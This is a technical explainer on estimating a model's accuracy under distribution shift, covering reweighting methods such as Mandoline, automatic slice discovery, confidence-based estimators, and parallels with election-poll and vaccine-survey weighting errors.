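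One easily overlooked axis is whether a source case has a label at all. A hospital may learn that a patient had pneumonia only if a doctor ordered a follow-up test, and doctors don't order tests at random. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, multiply the density ratio by a second weight, one divided by the chance that a patient of this kind got a label. A labeled patient from a group that doctors test half the time therefore counts double. On a database of intensive-care records, this combined correction tracked the true target error better than correcting for the shift or the missing labels alone.

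For each candidate, the modeller can calculate how far reweighting on it alone would move the accuracy estimate. This is the change in the slice's share between source and target, times the difference in the model's accuracy inside and outside the slice. If a slice grows from 10% to 30% of cases and the model is 10 percentage points less accurate inside it, reweighting lowers the estimate by 2 points. The modeller can usually leave out a slice with no accuracy difference, however much its share has changed.

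The same counts give a first check on overlap. A slice with 1% of the source and 30% of the target gives each of its source cases a weight of 30, and a slice with target cases but no source cases has no usable weight. The modeller can merge such a slice with a neighbouring one, drop it, or collect more source data. Other assumptions are harder to check. Ulichney and Coston note that a modeller can partly test from the data whether every kind of source patient has some chance of a label, but cannot directly test the covariate shift assumption.

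### The Mandoline algorithm

With one slice, the modeller can simply divide its target share by its source share. With ten yes-or-no slices there are 1,024 possible combinations, and many of them will contain few source cases or none. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues, called Mandoline, avoids estimating a separate weight for each combination. The user supplies the labelled source cases, the unlabelled target cases, the slices, a list of pairs of slices that depend on each other, and a correction matrix for each slice in each setting. The algorithm then works as follows:

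1. Split the source cases into two halves, one for learning the weights and one for scoring the model.
2. Turn each case into a row of numbers, φ. Each slice contributes +1 if the case is inside it, −1 if outside, and 0 if the rule gives no answer. Each dependent pair contributes the product of its two slices.
3. Find the coefficients δ that maximise (target average of δ·φ) − log(source average of exp(δ·φ)).
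4. Give each source case a weight proportional to exp(δ·φ), scaled so that the weights average one.
5. Multiply each score in the second half by its weight, and take the average.

At the maximum in step 3, every slice has the same share in the weighted source as in the target, and the two slices in each dependent pair agree equally often in both. For a single slice that grows from 20% to 60%, δ is about 0.90 and the weights are 3 and 0.5, the same as dividing the target shares by the source shares. The algorithm allows each slice at most one partner, so ten slices need no more than 15 coefficients. Using so few coefficients assumes that the pairs capture how slices shift together, so the weights will be wrong if three slices shift together in a way that the pairs don't capture.

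The correction matrices describe how reliable each slice is. Suppose again that the hospitals' files lack ages, and the modeller uses the word "retired" in the notes to identify patients aged 65 and over. Staff at the second hospital write shorter notes, so the word appears in a smaller share of the older patients' notes there.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Notes containing "retired" | 20% | 25% |
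| Patients 65 and over, if the word is present | 80% | 96% |
| Patients 65 and over, if the word is absent | 5% | 48% |

The last two rows are the correction matrices. Without them, the algorithm can use only the small rise in the word's share, from 20% to 25%, and the accuracy estimate barely moves, from 92.4% to 92.2%. The matrices let it calculate that the share of older patients rose from 20% to 60%, so an older patient should count 3 times and a younger one 0.5 times. Individual patients' ages aren't in its data, so it averages the two weights. A scan whose notes contain the word gets 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.5, and any other scan gets 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.625. If the model's accuracy at each age doesn't depend on the word, the estimate falls to 91.2%.

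Exact ages would have given 90.2%. Half of the error remains because younger and older patients whose notes contain "retired" get the same weight. Correct matrices set the slice-noise term of Theorem 1 to zero, but they can't restore information that the slice lacks. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the correction helped when the slices were moderately reliable. When the slices were unrelated to the true properties, the estimate did not adjust for the shift, with or without the correction. The main tests on real data used no correction, so the evidence for the matrices comes from simulations.

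### The 2021 experiments

Chen and colleagues (2021) compared Mandoline with three methods that weight on features, the numbers a neural network computes from an input. The best known of these methods trains a classifier to tell source cases from target cases and turns the classifier's probabilities into weights. The models used in the tests are small by today's standards.

The simplest test used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and models that classify each face as male or female. The team split the photographs so that 1% of the source and 30% of the target were blurry, and used the "blurry" label as the only slice. The larger of two networks scored 97.5% on sharp images and 91% on blurry ones, so the 29-point rise in blurry images should lower its accuracy by 0.29 × 6.5 = 1.9 points. Mandoline's estimates for this network were off by 0.16 points on average.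 The classifier-based method's estimates were off by 0.53 points, and those of the other two methods by 1.76, no better than making no correction. With one slice, Mandoline just divides each group's share of the target by its share of the source, so the result mostly shows the value of choosing the right axis. The team knew what had changed because it had created the shift itself.

Slices did not always give the lower error. In a test on toxic comments, with labels for eight identities such as "female", Mandoline's average error was 0.12 points and the classifier's was 0.03.

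In the next test, the shift was underspecified. Models classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. The source was SNLI, whose sentences come from a single genre, and the target was MNLI, which covers many. Chen and colleagues defined nine slices from the model's output, three by its answer and six by its entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over the answers. The table gives errors in percentage points across eight public models. The last column merges "contradicts" and "neither" into one answer.

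| Weighting method | Mean error | Largest error | Mean error, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 15.6 | 3.0 |
| Source-or-target classifier | 5.5 | 17.9 | 3.7 |
| Kernel mean matching | 5.7 | 14.6 | 3.3 |
| Least-squares fitting | 6.4 | 16.0 | 3.7 |
| Mandoline | 3.6 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

With two possible answers, every competing method did worse than no adjustment. Much of Mandoline's advantage seems to come from the slices, since simply dividing the frequencies of slice combinations gave the same largest errors. But the classifier and least-squares fitting still had large errors when run on the slices.

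Mandoline can still rank two models in the wrong order, which the averages don't show. BERT (a 2018 language model) trained on SNLI fell from 89.5% accuracy to 73.9% on MNLI, while BERT trained on MNLI rose from 78.6% to 84.6%. Mandoline adjusted both estimates in the right direction, to 79.9% and 79.6%, but a user who chose the model with the higher estimate would have picked the one that was almost 11 points less accurate. The classifier weights raised the estimates for all eight models, including the three whose accuracy fell.

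The hardest target was HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on lexical overlap. The second sentence in each pair reuses words from the first, as in "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor". Half of the HANS pairs are not entailments, compared with only 1.7% of the SNLI pairs with this kind of overlap. Chen and colleagues moved 300 labelled pairs, 1% of HANS, into the source and added slices one group at a time.

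| Slices | Mean error | What the new slices supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 16.9 points | Pairs with reused words, nearly all of them entailments in SNLI |
| + signs of non-entailment | 11.8 points | Negation and word order, as rough markers of the rare pairs that are not entailments |
| + sentence structure | 6.9 points | Substituted words, differences in length, and verb tense |
| + model entropy | 5.9 points | Cases where the model was unsure |
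| + source-or-target classifier | 0.6 points | A marker for the 300 HANS pairs |

The first slice put more weight on overlapping pairs, but mostly on ones with the wrong mix of answers. The next groups helped to pick out source pairs more like those in HANS. The last step used a classifier that had learned to separate the 300 HANS pairs perfectly from the 10,000 SNLI pairs, so weighting on its output gives each HANS pair a weight of about 34 and the SNLI pairs almost none. This amounts to testing the model on 300 labelled target cases. Such a test has a standard error of up to 2.9 points, so the average error of 0.6 is probably partly due to luck. Without those 300 pairs, perfect separation of source and target would have left no overlap to reweight. The 5.9 points is a better guide to what slices can do, although the earlier slices may have drawn on the 300 pairs too.

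### How many axes to include

Adding a relevant axis can remove bias, but it also makes the weights more uneven. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled cases and several independent slices that each grow from 20% to 60% of the data. As with age in the hospital example, weighting on one slice halves the effective sample size. Each further slice halves it again, so five slices leave the equivalent of about 31 cases. For a model with 90% accuracy, the standard error of the estimated accuracy rises from 0.9 percentage points with no weights to 1.3 with one slice and 5.4 with five.

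Adding a second slice raises the squared standard error from 1.8 to 3.6. If no other bias is present, the second slice therefore lowers the expected squared error only if it removes more than about 1.3 points of bias. With 100,000 cases, the threshold is 0.13 points. A modeller with a large dataset can therefore use more slices, while one with a small dataset may do better with only the two or three that change the estimate most.

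Reweighting on an irrelevant axis has drawbacks and no benefit, and in the worst case it ruins the estimate. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the source and target data share no values of an irrelevant feature, as with the menu language in the delivery example. Every source case then gets a weight of zero, so the estimated accuracy is zero for any model.

Milder versions also do harm. In one simulation, every target case carried an irrelevant mark that few source cases had. When the mark was rare enough in the source, using a classifier to weight on everything did worse than making no correction, while the error with Mandoline was about 1% of the original gap. Another simulation added irrelevant random measurements to 1,000 source cases. Once there were about as many measurements as cases, the classifier could memorise which setting each case came from, and its weights again did no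 better than using no weights.

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of axes for tabular data. Its weights have the same exponential form as Mandoline's and are as close to equal as possible while matching chosen statistics of the target. The method sorts each feature and the model's prediction into ten bins each, and matches the target's share in every bin. Matching only averages isn't enough, because a source with half its patients aged 40 and half aged 60 has the same average age as a target with half aged 20 and half aged 80. Amoukou and colleagues report estimates of target error 30% to 70% better than those of earlier methods.

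One method for explaining a shift reweights the data on one subset of features after another, measures how far each result still is from the target data, and keeps the smallest subset that comes within 5% of the best match. The search covers only recorded features. Because it selects features that reproduce the shift, it can include one that changed a lot but is irrelevant to accuracy, so the modeller still has to check which of the selected features matter.

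### Searching for slices automatically

Other methods look for slices that nobody has already defined. Most look for *error slices*. *GH-ESD* (2025) gives the traditional definition of these as groups whose average error exceeds the overall average by a set amount. Reweighting also depends on whether a group's share changes between source and target. An error slice found in source data may be no more common in the target, and a group on which the model does unusually well also matters if its share changes.

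*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model read unlabelled examples and propose patterns in the text, each written as a short yes-or-no test in code. The method keeps patterns that are associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edits each pattern out of the text without changing the correct label, and the method checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. On MNLI, it found lexical overlap and negation, two of the cues that Chen and colleagues had written by hand. Nine of its ten patterns affected a BERT model and six affected RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, so two models trained on the same data can need different lists.

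On toxic comments, the method recovered six of the eight identities in the dataset without using the identity labels. It missed "male" and "female", which a person would have put near the top of the list. Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that their method can't detect topic, style or anything else that a yes-or-no rule can't express.

For images, *SPELUNKA* (2026) takes candidate axes from automatic captions. One model describes each picture, another extracts items such as "smartphone" or "brick wall", and the method merges different names for the same thing. This needs no list of groups, but it can only find what a caption mentions. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, show that image models also use traces that people can't see, such as those left by compression or the make of the camera. They recompressed training images so that each kind of object tended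 to have its own compression settings. The stronger this link was, the more the model relied on the traces, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell. Scanner type in the hospital example could easily be an axis of this kind. The modeller can check for such traces by training a simple classifier to predict the scanner from the model's features, but only if the files record the scanner and someone has thought to test for it.

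In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) trace errors to particular concepts by using a model that first predicts human-readable concepts and then bases its answer on them. They tested the method on bird photographs in which the background usually gives away the type of bird. The planted failures were land birds over water and water birds over land. In the slice, or group of images, that best matched each planted group, an average of 83% of the ten most typical images belonged to that group, against 62% for Domino, an older method, and 25% or less for four others. The model's concepts included the background, so the cause of the failures was already among them. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, CB-SLICE also found an unplanted failure, in which the model read the right-hand 3 as a 2.

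A search that tries many slices will find some that look bad by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, compare each slice's error difference with the differences they get after shuffling the slice labels, and then use held-out cases to check the slices that pass. In an audit of 160 questions, they confirmed that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, failed more often on questions needing three lookups in linked tables than on those needing one (65% against 7.5%). On two public benchmarks, they confirmed none of 48 candidate slices.

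That result provides little evidence about moderate differences. In simulations with similar sample sizes, the procedure confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time, and it reached an 80% success rate only when the difference was at least 36 points. Portable scanners lowered the hospital model's performance on younger patients by 15 points, so an audit of this size would probably miss that drop.

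An annotator can help with the search by judging whether selected errors belong to the same pattern. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*. For several slices of toxic comments, they got competitive accuracy with only 2% to 10% of the membership labels. The method saves labour once the annotator can recognise the pattern.

The number of slices such methods miss is hard to measure. Benchmarks plant known slices in the data, as in the 886 test settings that *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses, and measure how well a method recovers them, but ordinary data has no list of true slices to check against. *HiBug2* (2025) notes this problem and reports that fixing one slice improved performance on slices that overlapped with it, so even the number of separate faults is unclear.

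### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Another group of methods does not need a list of axes and instead predicts accuracy from the model's confidence in its answers. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) learn a confidence threshold from labelled source data. If the model is 92% accurate on that data, they set the threshold so that 92% of source cases exceed it. The predicted accuracy is then the share of target cases above the threshold. Their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The baselines for the estimator *ALSA* (2025) include both this method and reweighting on confidence-based slices.

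These methods work if the model becomes less confident as it becomes less accurate. Chen and colleagues found this with sentiment models trained on film reviews, using slices based only on the models' output. Their accuracy estimates for four other collections were off by an average of 0.2 to 4.7 points, even though accuracy on Twitter messages fell by as much as 23 points.

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, found a shift where a model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. They trained image models on broad categories such as "dog", then tested them on breeds and other subtypes absent from training. In one typical case, accuracy fell from 91% to 61% while average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%. Estimating the loss of accuracy from the loss of confidence would have given 11 points instead of 30. Su and colleagues also blurred or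 otherwise damaged familiar images until the model lost as much accuracy as it had on new subtypes. Confidence fell by 17 points on average for the damaged images, against 10 for the new subtypes. A slice based on uncertainty is therefore more useful for damaged images than for unfamiliar cases that look normal.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds a second, general-purpose model, because earlier estimators use evidence only from the model under test. This helps when the two models make different mistakes. *ODD* (2025) instead tries to give a lower bound on accuracy and reports how often the true accuracy is at least as high as predicted, which suits a user who mainly wants to avoid overestimates.

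### Why nobody can certify that the list is complete

Suppose two target hospitals have exactly the same scans. At the first, a given scan means pneumonia as often as it did in the source, but at the second, a new illness produces the same shadows on the lungs, so the model is wrong more often. Without labels, the two hospitals' data are identical, so any method must give the same estimate for both. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms this in simulations where only the outcomes changed and none of its warning measures moved. Garg and colleagues prove that identifying a model's accuracy on unlabelled data is in general as hard as identifying the best possible predictor. Every label-free method therefore relies on an assumption about the shift, stated or not. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026),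 the usual one is covariate shift.

That assumption would rule out the second hospital, but the modeller would still have to find every relevant property of the input. Each search can find only differences that its rules, captions or concepts can express and that are large enough to show up in the sample. When Ravuru and Srivastava's method found nothing among 95 candidate patterns in one dataset, they could not tell whether there was nothing to find or their rules could not express it. A score on labelled target cases avoids this problem because it includes the effect of every axis, whether or not anyone has identified it.

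## Checking reweighted estimates against the truth in election polls and vaccine surveys

Election pollsters can check their estimates against the official count after every election, whereas a hospital that hands over its model may never learn how far off its accuracy estimate was. Pollsters ask a sample of people how they will vote and reweight the answers to match the electorate on known axes such as age and sex. The source is the people who answer the poll, the target is the people who vote, and the average answer takes the place of the model's accuracy. As before, residual bias arises if people who answer vote differently from people who don't answer but match them on the weighting variables.

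The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, reviewed the final polls of the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. Its reviews measure error on the margin, the Democrat's share minus the Republican's. The average absolute error is the typical size of a miss in either direction. Opposite misses cancel in the average signed error, so it shows the bias the polls share, which averaging more polls can't remove.

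### Education in the 2016 polls

In 2016 the national polls gave Hillary Clinton an average lead of about 3 points, and she won the popular vote by 2. State polls also showed her narrowly ahead in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, but Donald Trump won all three. Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, attribute part of the error to education. People with degrees are more likely to answer polls, and in 2016 they were also more likely to vote for Clinton. Pollsters who didn't weight on education therefore overestimated her support.

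Polls had over-represented graduates for years with little harm to their estimates. In 2012 this was because the most and least educated voters both favoured the Democrat, but in 2016 support for the Democrat rose steadily with education. The figures below are invented, but they follow those two patterns.

| Education | Share of voters | Share of respondents | Democratic lead, 2012 pattern | Democratic lead, 2016 pattern |
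|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 30% | 20% | +10 | −20 |
| Some college or a bachelor's degree | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Postgraduate degree | 20% | 30% | +10 | +20 |
| **All voters** | | | **+5** | **−2** |
| **All respondents** | | | **+5** | **+2** |

The same people answer the poll in both years. With the 2012 pattern, the extra postgraduates stand in for the missing voters with little schooling, and the poll is exactly right. With the 2016 pattern, it is 4 points off and shows the wrong winner.

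The University of New Hampshire's pollsters did not weight on education because it had made no difference in earlier elections. Their final 2016 poll had Hillary Clinton 11 points ahead in the state, and she won by 0.4. Weighting on education would have given a tie. In Michigan, the same correction would have cut her lead in a Michigan State University poll from 17 points to 10, but she lost the state by 0.2. Most of that poll's interviews took place before mid-October, so it missed a late swing to Trump that no weighting could have corrected for.

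Only 2 of the 11 final Michigan polls appear to have weighted on education, compared with about half of the national ones. It is less clear that education explains the errors of online polls. Among five online pollsters who used volunteers, the two who didn't weight on education did about as well as the three who did.

Reweighting made CNN's 2016 Florida poll less accurate. The raw data had the margin almost exactly right, but the weights and the likely-voter model (the pollster's rule for deciding who will turn out) raised the share of Black respondents from 10% to 14%. Black respondents favoured Hillary Clinton by 92 points, so the adjustment moved the estimate several points too far towards her. The same adjustment would probably have helped in a year with higher Democratic turnout. Across the battleground polls for which Kennedy and colleagues had raw data, however, adjustment reduced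 the error by about 2 points.

### Why the 2020 polls missed

By 2020 most pollsters had begun adjusting for education. Of the 317 late state polls that reported their adjustments, 92% did so. Yet *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2022) found that the final polls were too favourable to Joe Biden by 3.9 points nationally and 4.3 points in the states. The average absolute error of the national polls, 4.5 points, was the largest in 40 years.

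In *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling*, Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025) later recalculated the errors for both years from one dataset covering all types of contest. The absolute error hardly changed, from 5.2 points in 2016 to 5.3 in 2020, but the signed error rose from 3.1 to 4.6 because more polls missed in the same direction.

The 2020 task force, led by the political scientist Josh Clinton, ruled out several explanations as the main cause.

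| Proposed cause | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Late deciders chose Trump | People who decided in the last week were as likely to support Biden |
| Pollsters had the wrong mix of ages, races or education levels | Reweighting the polls to match the result hardly changed these shares |
| Trump supporters hid their views from interviewers | The error appeared in every mode of interview and was larger in races without Trump |
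| One side's supporters said they would vote but didn't | In official records, both sides were equally likely to vote after saying they would |
| Polls had too many early voters | The share planning to vote on Election Day closely matched the official figure |

The task force could not test whether the Republicans who answered polls voted like the Republicans who didn't. Suppose that half of all voters are Republicans and that 95% of them back Trump, but only 91% of the Republicans who answer polls do, with the rest backing Biden. A poll with exactly the right share of Republicans would then overstate Biden's margin by 4 points, which is about the size of the actual error. Clinton and colleagues consider this scenario reasonable, because Trump had told his supporters that polls were fake. To check it, they would need to know how people who refused to answer voted, but ballots are secret.

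Reweighting on how people had voted in 2016 didn't fully remove the error either. To reproduce the 2020 result, the task force had to give Trump a much larger 2016 margin than his real one. Either the 2016 voters who returned in 2020 were more pro-Trump than the 2016 electorate as a whole, or the Trump voters who answered polls were less loyal than those who didn't. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Pollsters can measure their remaining bias from an election result, but they can't tell from it which unmodelled shift caused the bias.

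### Weighting on past vote

Pollsters responded by adding political axes. According to *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote* (Kennedy, 2026), almost 70% of national polls in 2024 weighted on party affiliation or past vote. To weight on past vote, a pollster asks people how they voted in the last presidential election and weights the sample to match the official result. Most people vote the same way from one presidential election to the next, so past vote is closely related to the vote the pollster wants to estimate.

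It also has an official target, which party affiliation lacks. Strength In Numbers' *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party* (2026) describes a poll that takes one of its party targets from a three-year average of other surveys. As the title suggests, the choice of target affects the Democrats' lead.

There is good evidence that this kind of weighting reduces error. Pasek and colleagues reweighted the raw data from dozens of 2024 samples in the same way.

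| Variables used for weighting | Average bias towards Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6 points |
| Demographics | 5.5 points |
| Demographics and 2020 vote | 3.4 points |

The last row covers fewer samples because some had no record of the 2020 vote, but the improvement is large. Reweighting on the known axes removed more than half of the bias. The polls published in the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign also did well, with an average absolute error of 3.3 points, and state presidential polls had their smallest error since 1944. They still leaned towards Democrats by 2.7 points. Weighting on past vote doesn't explain all of the improvement, since some firms did about as well without it.

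The 2024 polls also agreed with each other more closely. In battleground states, their typical spread around the average fell from 3.3 points in 2020 to 2.3. Some observers suspected that firms were adjusting their results to match their competitors', but Pasek and colleagues found no evidence of this and think the most likely cause is that firms now use similar methods. Polls with the same weights can have the same residual bias, so close agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

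Weighting on past vote also depends on people reporting that vote correctly. Suppose 500 of 1,000 voters chose Trump last time and 500 chose Kamala Harris. Ten of the Trump voters now favour the Democrats and tell the pollster they voted for Harris. Everyone else still supports the same party and reports their past vote correctly. The Democrats' true lead is 510 to 490, or 2 points. But the pollster counts 510 reported Harris voters and 490 reported Trump voters, weights both groups back to 500, and reports a tie. Nuttycombe and Foley estimate in *Total Recall Bias* that such errors understate the Democrats by 1 to 2 points.

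A panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly, can reduce the problem. Pew Research Center explains in *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* that it asks most of its panel how they voted straight after an election and checks official records to see who turned out. It began weighting on past vote in June 2025, which moved its estimates by less than a point on average, partly because it already weighted on party. Pew expects the method to work best while the same kinds of people keep avoiding polls, and does not assume it will work indefinitely.

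### The 2026 midterms

In November 2026 the polls missed in the other direction. Keeter (2026) concludes in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* that they correctly pointed to Democratic gains but generally understated them. In the last three weeks before the election, polls of the national House vote had Democrats ahead by about 9 points, and by mid-November the party was on track to win by about 14. Morris (2026) reports in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points across all races with nearly complete counts.

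| Election | Average signed error (plus means too Democratic) |
|---|---|
| 2016 | +3.1 |
| 2018 | +0.1 |
| 2020 | +4.6 |
| 2022 | −0.6 |
| 2024 | +2.7 |
| 2026 | −3.5 |

The 2026 figure is based on polling averages and the others on individual polls, so the sizes of the errors are only roughly comparable, but the sign clearly changed. A pollster who had corrected the 2026 polls by subtracting the 2024 bias would have increased the miss from 3.5 points to 6.2.

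*Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) raises the possibility that the corrections for earlier misses contributed to this one. Morris's own poll suggests how this could have happened. It weighted all adults to match Trump's 1.5-point win in the 2024 two-party vote. But the respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026 had favoured Harris by 5.2 points in 2024, and a large survey of actual voters found almost the same margin. Those respondents in Morris's poll preferred Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result. Morris concludes that the better polls reached the right people but guessed wrongly which of them would turn out. The models that relied most on people's voting history appear to have been the most wrong.

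A calculation from Morris's figures shows how large this effect could be. In the survey of actual voters, Harris voters backed Democrats by 97% to 2%, and Trump voters backed Republicans by 91% to 7%. Among people who had voted for either candidate, Democrats would lead by about 10 points if the electorate had favoured Harris by 5 points, but by only about 4 with the 2024 mix. A pollster who forced the *likely voters* to match the 2024 result would therefore have started with a Democratic lead almost 6 points too low, even if every respondent had answered honestly.

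Morris acknowledges that this check could miss some kinds of nonresponse, such as Trump voters who had switched sides and stopped answering polls. The errors also varied widely between firms polling the same electorate. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five pollsters in up to six close Senate races and found average errors from 2.1 to 7.15 points. Every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrats.

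### Three surveys of vaccination in 2021

Election pollsters have to guess who will vote. US surveys of Covid-19 vaccination had an easier task because they targeted all adults and asked about something people had already done. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these surveys with the official count of adults who had received at least one dose.

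| Survey | Responses | Main weighting variables | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Age and gender | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 every two weeks | Age, sex, race and education | 14 points too high |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 a week | These four, plus region, city or country, income and party | Much smaller, and usually within its margin of error |

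The official count had errors too, but even if it was off by 5%, Delphi-Facebook was still at least 14 points too high and the Census survey at least 11. The Census survey's error was almost as large even though it weighted on race and education, which Delphi-Facebook did not, so those two variables can't explain all of the error.

The surveys also recruited people differently. Delphi-Facebook invited Facebook users through the site, and the Census Bureau emailed and texted households whose contact details it had. Few people responded to either. Ipsos had built its panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses and gave internet access to people who had none. The comparison can't separate the benefit of better recruitment from that of a longer list of axes.

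The bias grew as more people got vaccinated, so the large surveys overstated both the vaccination rate and its rise. A constant bias would have canceled out when researchers compared one week with the next.

### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng had already published a formula that explains how so many responses can be worth so little, in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* (2018). Suppose a population has N people, of whom n answer a survey, and let f = n / N. Let G be a person's true answer, and let R be 1 for people who respond and 0 for everyone else. The average answer in the sample is the population average of R × G, divided by f. Subtracting the true average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so

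sample average − true average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ, the correlation between responding and the answer, measures data quality. The middle factor depends only on the quantity of data, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers. The identity is exact and needs no assumption about how people came to respond. A similar identity holds for weighted surveys.

To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat the May 2021 Delphi-Facebook survey as unweighted. There were about 255 million US adults, so 250,000 responses give f ≈ 0.001 and a quantity factor of about 32. About 60% of adults had received a dose, so σ = √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49. An error of 0.17 then requires a ρ of only 0.17 / (32 × 0.49) ≈ 0.011.

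Vaccinated people were about 2.2 times as likely to respond as unvaccinated people, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.011. If the survey had doubled its sample while this ratio stayed the same, the error would still have been 17 points. In a random sample, ρ is typically about 1/√N, or 0.00006 here.

A random sample of k people has a typical error of σ / √k. Setting this equal to the actual error of 0.17 gives k = 0.24 / 0.0289 ≈ 8. The 250,000 responses were therefore about as informative as eight randomly chosen adults who all answered. The usual 95% margin of error for that many responses is 0.2 points, but the actual error was 17 points.

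In his own example, from the 2016 election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for Trump support. With that correlation, responses from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

The same conversion shows how much reweighting helps. If answers are scored as +1 for one party and −1 for the other, σ is about 1 in a close race. The unweighted 2024 samples, with an average bias of 8.6 points, were about as accurate as a random sample of 135 voters. Weighting on demographics raised the equivalent sample size to about 330, and adding the 2020 vote raised it to about 865. These figures leave out each poll's own sampling error.

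In the hospital example, the accuracy estimate still had a bias of 7.2 points after reweighting on age, and the true accuracy was 83%. Since 0.83 × 0.17 / 0.072² ≈ 27, the reweighted estimate is about as good as one from 27 randomly chosen, labelled scans at the second hospital, however many scans the first hospital has. Without reweighting, the estimate would be about as good as one from 16 such scans.

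## Measuring how much of a performance change the known axes explain

Suppose the second hospital now labels some of its own scans, and the model is right on 83.0% of them, against 92.4% at the first hospital. The staff can now measure the model's accuracy directly, but they still need to know what to do about the 9.4-point drop. If older patients account for most of it, reweighting the training data may help. If not, the modeller's list of known changes is incomplete.

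### The order of the changes

The modeller can still see only age, but now has labels from both hospitals and can calculate four accuracies. The first two are the model's unweighted accuracies at each hospital. The third comes from reweighting the first hospital's scans to match the second's age distribution, and the fourth from reweighting the second hospital's scans to match the first's.

| | Accuracy at each age as in the source | Accuracy at each age as in the target |
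|---|---|---|
| Source's ages | 92.4% | 86.0% |
| Target's ages | 90.2% | 83.0% |

Two routes lead from the top left of the table to the bottom right. If the ages change first, accuracy falls from 92.4% to 90.2%, so age accounts for 2.2 points, or 23% of the drop. If the ages change last, accuracy falls from 86.0% to 83.0%, so age accounts for 3.0 points, or 32%. Both figures are correct. The share of older patients rises by 40 percentage points either way, but the model does 5.5 points worse on older patients than on younger ones at the first hospital and 7.5 points worse at the second, where more scans come from portable machines. The extra 0.8 points come from the interaction between age and scanner type, so they can't be attributed to either alone. Averaging the two routes gives 2.6 points, but that is only a convention. A claim that age "explains" some percentage of a drop therefore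 means little without the order of the calculation.

### A shared mix of cases

Both routes also need full overlap. In another pair of hospitals, the first hospital's patients might be half children and half adults under 65, while the second's are half adults under 65 and half older adults. Changing the ages first would require the model's accuracy on older patients at the first hospital, which has none.

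Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, get round this by comparing the two settings only on a *shared mix*, made up of the kinds of case that are reasonably common in both. If q(x) is the share of each kind of case in that mix, they use

q(x) ∝ p_s(x) p_t(x) / (p_s(x) + p_t(x))

which is small whenever either setting has few such cases. They then split the change in performance into three steps. With m_s(x) and m_t(x) as the model's mean performance on cases of kind x in the source and the target:

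target − source = Σ [q(x) − p_s(x)] m_s(x) + Σ q(x) [m_t(x) − m_s(x)] + Σ [p_t(x) − q(x)] m_t(x)

The middle sum is the effect of conditional shift, and the sums on either side are effects of the changing mix. Every step uses only performance that could have been observed.

In the running hospital example, the formula gives a shared mix with 64% younger patients and 36% older ones.

| Step | Accuracy | Drop |
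|---|---|---|
| From the source's ages to the shared ages | 92.4% to 91.5% | 0.9 points |
| From the source's accuracy at each age to the target's | 91.5% to 84.8% | 6.7 points |
| From the shared ages to the target's ages | 84.8% to 83.0% | 1.8 points |

Age now accounts for 2.7 points, between the earlier figures of 2.2 and 3.0. The order still matters because part of the change in ages is evaluated with the source's accuracies and part with the target's, and Cai and colleagues concede that this division is somewhat arbitrary. The choice of shared mix is also a convention. Cai and colleagues discuss another option, using the smaller of the two hospitals' shares at each age. It would change the middle figure here by less than 0.1 points, and they found that their own conclusions depended little on this choice.

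For the hospitals with the children, the shared mix contains only adults under 65. Suppose the first hospital's accuracy is 96% on children and 92% on adults, and the second's is 86% on adults and 76% on older patients. Overall accuracy falls from 94% to 81%. Losing the children accounts for 2 of the 13 points, conditional shift among adults for 6, and gaining the older patients for 5. But those last 5 points could include some conditional shift. We can't tell from the first hospital's data, which includes no older patients, whether they are hard for the model everywhere or only at the second hospital.

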